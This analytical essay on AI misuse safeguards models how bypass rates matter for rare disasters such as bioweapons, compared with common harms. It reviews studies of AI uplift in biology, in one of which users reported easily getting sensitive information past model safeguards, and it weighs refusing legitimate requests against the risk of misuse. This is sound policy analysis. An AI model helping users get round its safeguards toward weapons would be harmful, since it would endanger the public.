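Every safeguard in the earlier cases stopped some people but not others. Whether that counts as success depends mainly on how much damage one person can do after getting past it.

### Spread-out harm and single disasters

Drivers who bypassed the 1974 seat-belt interlock mostly endangered themselves. If 40% of drivers bypass such a device and the other 60% buckle up because of it, it provides about 60% of the benefit it would have if nobody bypassed it. The share is lower if the people who bypass it are those who need it most, such as high-mileage drivers.

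Diesel controls prevented about 85% of the NOx they could have prevented, even though owners had removed them from roughly 15% of pickups. Those pickups emitted three-quarters of the class's NOx, which makes the controls look like a counterexample, but the class would have emitted about five times as much NOx as it did if every owner had removed them.

Other harms, such as an engineered pandemic, need only one success. Suppose n people each make one attempt to bypass a safeguard, and each has an independent probability q of succeeding. They all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

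1 − (1 − q)^n

The table applies this to 50 attempts.

| Bypass probability q | Spread-out harm prevented | Chance that at least one of 50 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | Practically 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 5% |

A 1% bypass rate would have been a great success for safeguards on seat belts or diesel engines. But if 50 people seek a model's help with a weapon, and each has an independent 1% chance of bypassing its safeguards, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

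### When attempts are not independent

The formula suits machine guards fairly well, because bypassing one guard has little effect on the next. It fails when people can copy a bypass. After the first success, q is close to 1 for everyone else. The first person to succeed need not be dangerous, so n counts everyone working on a bypass, including hobbyists and researchers.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If all 50 people rely on the same trick and the developer has blocked it, they all fail. In the extreme case, where they either all succeed or all fail, the chance that someone gets through is q, or 1% instead of 39%. This helps somewhat with hosted models, where one repair protects every user. But a patient attacker can make 50 attempts alone and learn from each failure.

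An average bypass rate can also hide a route that the safeguard doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Perhaps none of those contractors wanted a weapon, but filters elsewhere, however strong, could not have blocked the chats of any who did.

### Common misuse and rare disasters

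Fraud and fake sexual images of real people are common. Each incident can devastate the victim, but it doesn't endanger thousands of lives. A safeguard that stops most users is therefore well worth having, even if determined users get past it. It probably works better against sexual images than against fraud, because someone acting on impulse may not bother to install an uncensored model, whereas a scammer earns money from the effort. A scammer can also target thousands of people, so the share of users who bypass the safeguard may understate the remaining harm.

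Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. All of it, except one case of illicit distillation, involved models below the company's most capable class. The stricter filters on the most capable models might explain this, but the public had no access to those models for most of the period.

Hacking falls in between, because an attack can affect one laptop or a whole hospital. WDBO reports Anthropic's view that lone individuals can now create threats they could not have created a year earlier. If so, more people could now cause a large disaster by hacking, and stopping most of them is less reassuring than it was.

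Biological weapons are the clearest case of rare, severe harm. Few people would try to make one, but a safeguard would have to stop nearly everyone who did.

### How much a model helps

A safeguard matters only if the model was the missing part. Let s₁ be a person's chance of carrying out a harmful project with the model's help, and s₀ the chance without it. If everyone who attempts the project would use the model, a safeguard with bypass probability q lowers the average chance of success by

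(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)

If the model adds nothing, s₁ equals s₀ and even a perfect safeguard prevents nothing.

The largest laboratory trial found no clear difference between novices who had AI models and novices who had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked on tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The main result was the share who completed all three core tasks, which was 5.2% of the group with AI models and 6.6% of the group without them.

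That is nine people in total, too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

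Some of the failures came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts from a task in which participants assembled DNA. Only 29 participants in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked, although the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right materials. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate of the hands-on work was as high as 41%, and clumsy laboratory work was less of an obstacle than the original count suggested. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the other participants, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

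Models helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, but it suggests q was high for those models.

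The weight we should give the laboratory trial depends on how long practical skills take to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner needs days or weeks to learn basic manual techniques, but years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, inexperience would delay a determined person by months at most.

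Developers' own tests suggest that AI models are giving more help to people with some training. In a trial Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Graders checked the protocols for 18 errors, each of which would guarantee failure. Biologists using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In June, Anthropic reported that non-expert teams using Mythos 5 felt they had received moderate to high help in planning a biological attack, though every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise on defending crops, two of three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists.

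Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The tests behind this conclusion were small, and Anthropic was judging its own product. The results still agree with *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought relevant to real risks.

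Succeeding in a laboratory is not enough to cause an outbreak. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and specialists to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently expected other obstacles to stop many of the additional people who succeeded. The same group had badly overestimated novices' success in the original trial, predicting 27% with models, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

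### What delay is worth

Delaying AI misuse, unlike delaying the cracking of a game, helps mainly if someone uses the time to improve defences. T is again the period of protection in months, and M is the number of months until those defences are ready. If T is shorter than M and an attack is equally likely in every month, the safeguard removes T/M of the exposure over those M months.

Suppose the delay, T, is five months. If software companies need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, the safeguard removes 83% of the exposure. If better vaccines and ventilation take five years, the safeguard removes only 8%. The same delay therefore protects far more against hacking than against a pandemic.

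AI may also shorten the delay. Some developers withhold details of specialised biology tools to limit misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email. The malicious part is the attachment or linked website, which the model never sees. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist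 needs to ask are about ordinary biology.

A model that lacks the context of a request will help some criminals and refuse many harmless requests. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They accept a few exceptions, including sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used. They also think monitoring accounts is much easier than judging single requests, because one account may have made hundreds of requests.

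Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements don't help. His reply is most convincing where helping a malicious user would do far more harm than refusing a legitimate one. A model can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist, but its developer can choose to have it refuse both if the possible harm is great enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this trade-off for nude images. They consider it worthwhile to refuse all such requests, even though a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented.

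Anthropic made a similar choice in August when it relaxed its biology filters but kept blocking virology and toxicology, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Defences outside the model are also weaker in biology, because no defence stops a new virus as cheaply as a scanner stops a malicious email.

Developers can also supply some of the missing context by vetting users before loosening safeguards for them. Vetting supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that context determines what is safe, but it also makes refusals more useful.

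Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers can't vet users or stop them from removing the refusals. It is also stronger for fraud than for biological weapons, because email scanners and banks can catch much of the fraud that a model's safeguards miss.

### Safeguards that nobody writes about

The older cases are a biased sample because they were chosen for their well-documented bypasses. Researchers seldom survey how people defeat a safeguard that nobody minds. The cases are therefore better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often.

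Child-resistant packaging has lasted as a safeguard. The 1970 American law, quoted in *Chasing red herrings*, requires packaging that children under five find significantly difficult to open within a reasonable time and that normal adults can use without difficulty. The law explicitly does not require the packaging to stop every child. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* cites a fall of nearly 45% in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission credit the rules with saving more than 900 children.

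The child-resistant cap only delays a child until an adult steps in. It stays in use because it delays adults by just a few seconds, and toddlers who open it don't teach others how. A hosted model's provider can monitor accounts and step in the same way, but nobody does this for a downloaded model. The selection bias matters more for hosted models, where users who give up after a refusal leave little trace, than for open-weight models, where thousands of uncensored versions already show that people remove refusals.

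Compliant packs can be much safer than non-compliant ones even though more than half of child poisonings still involve medicines in compliant packs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of packs are compliant and account for 55% of poisonings. Each non-compliant pack would then be about 16 times as likely as a compliant one to be involved in a poisoning.

Britain's 1998 limits on pack sizes of paracetamol, a common painkiller, raise the same problem. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* cites a London study in which 46% of overdose patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the rules. This figure leaves out everyone whom the limits kept out of hospital, so it does not measure how often people got around them. Most studies of the limits found small benefits, though two from Scotland found none.

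Most of the earlier bypass rates also rest on unreliable denominators or specialists' estimates. Only the 1974 interlock rate comes from asking a large sample of ordinary users. An error of ten percentage points would hardly change the assessment of a seat-belt device, but the assessment of a safeguard against a single disaster depends on whether q is 1% or 0.1%, and none of these methods could measure that difference.
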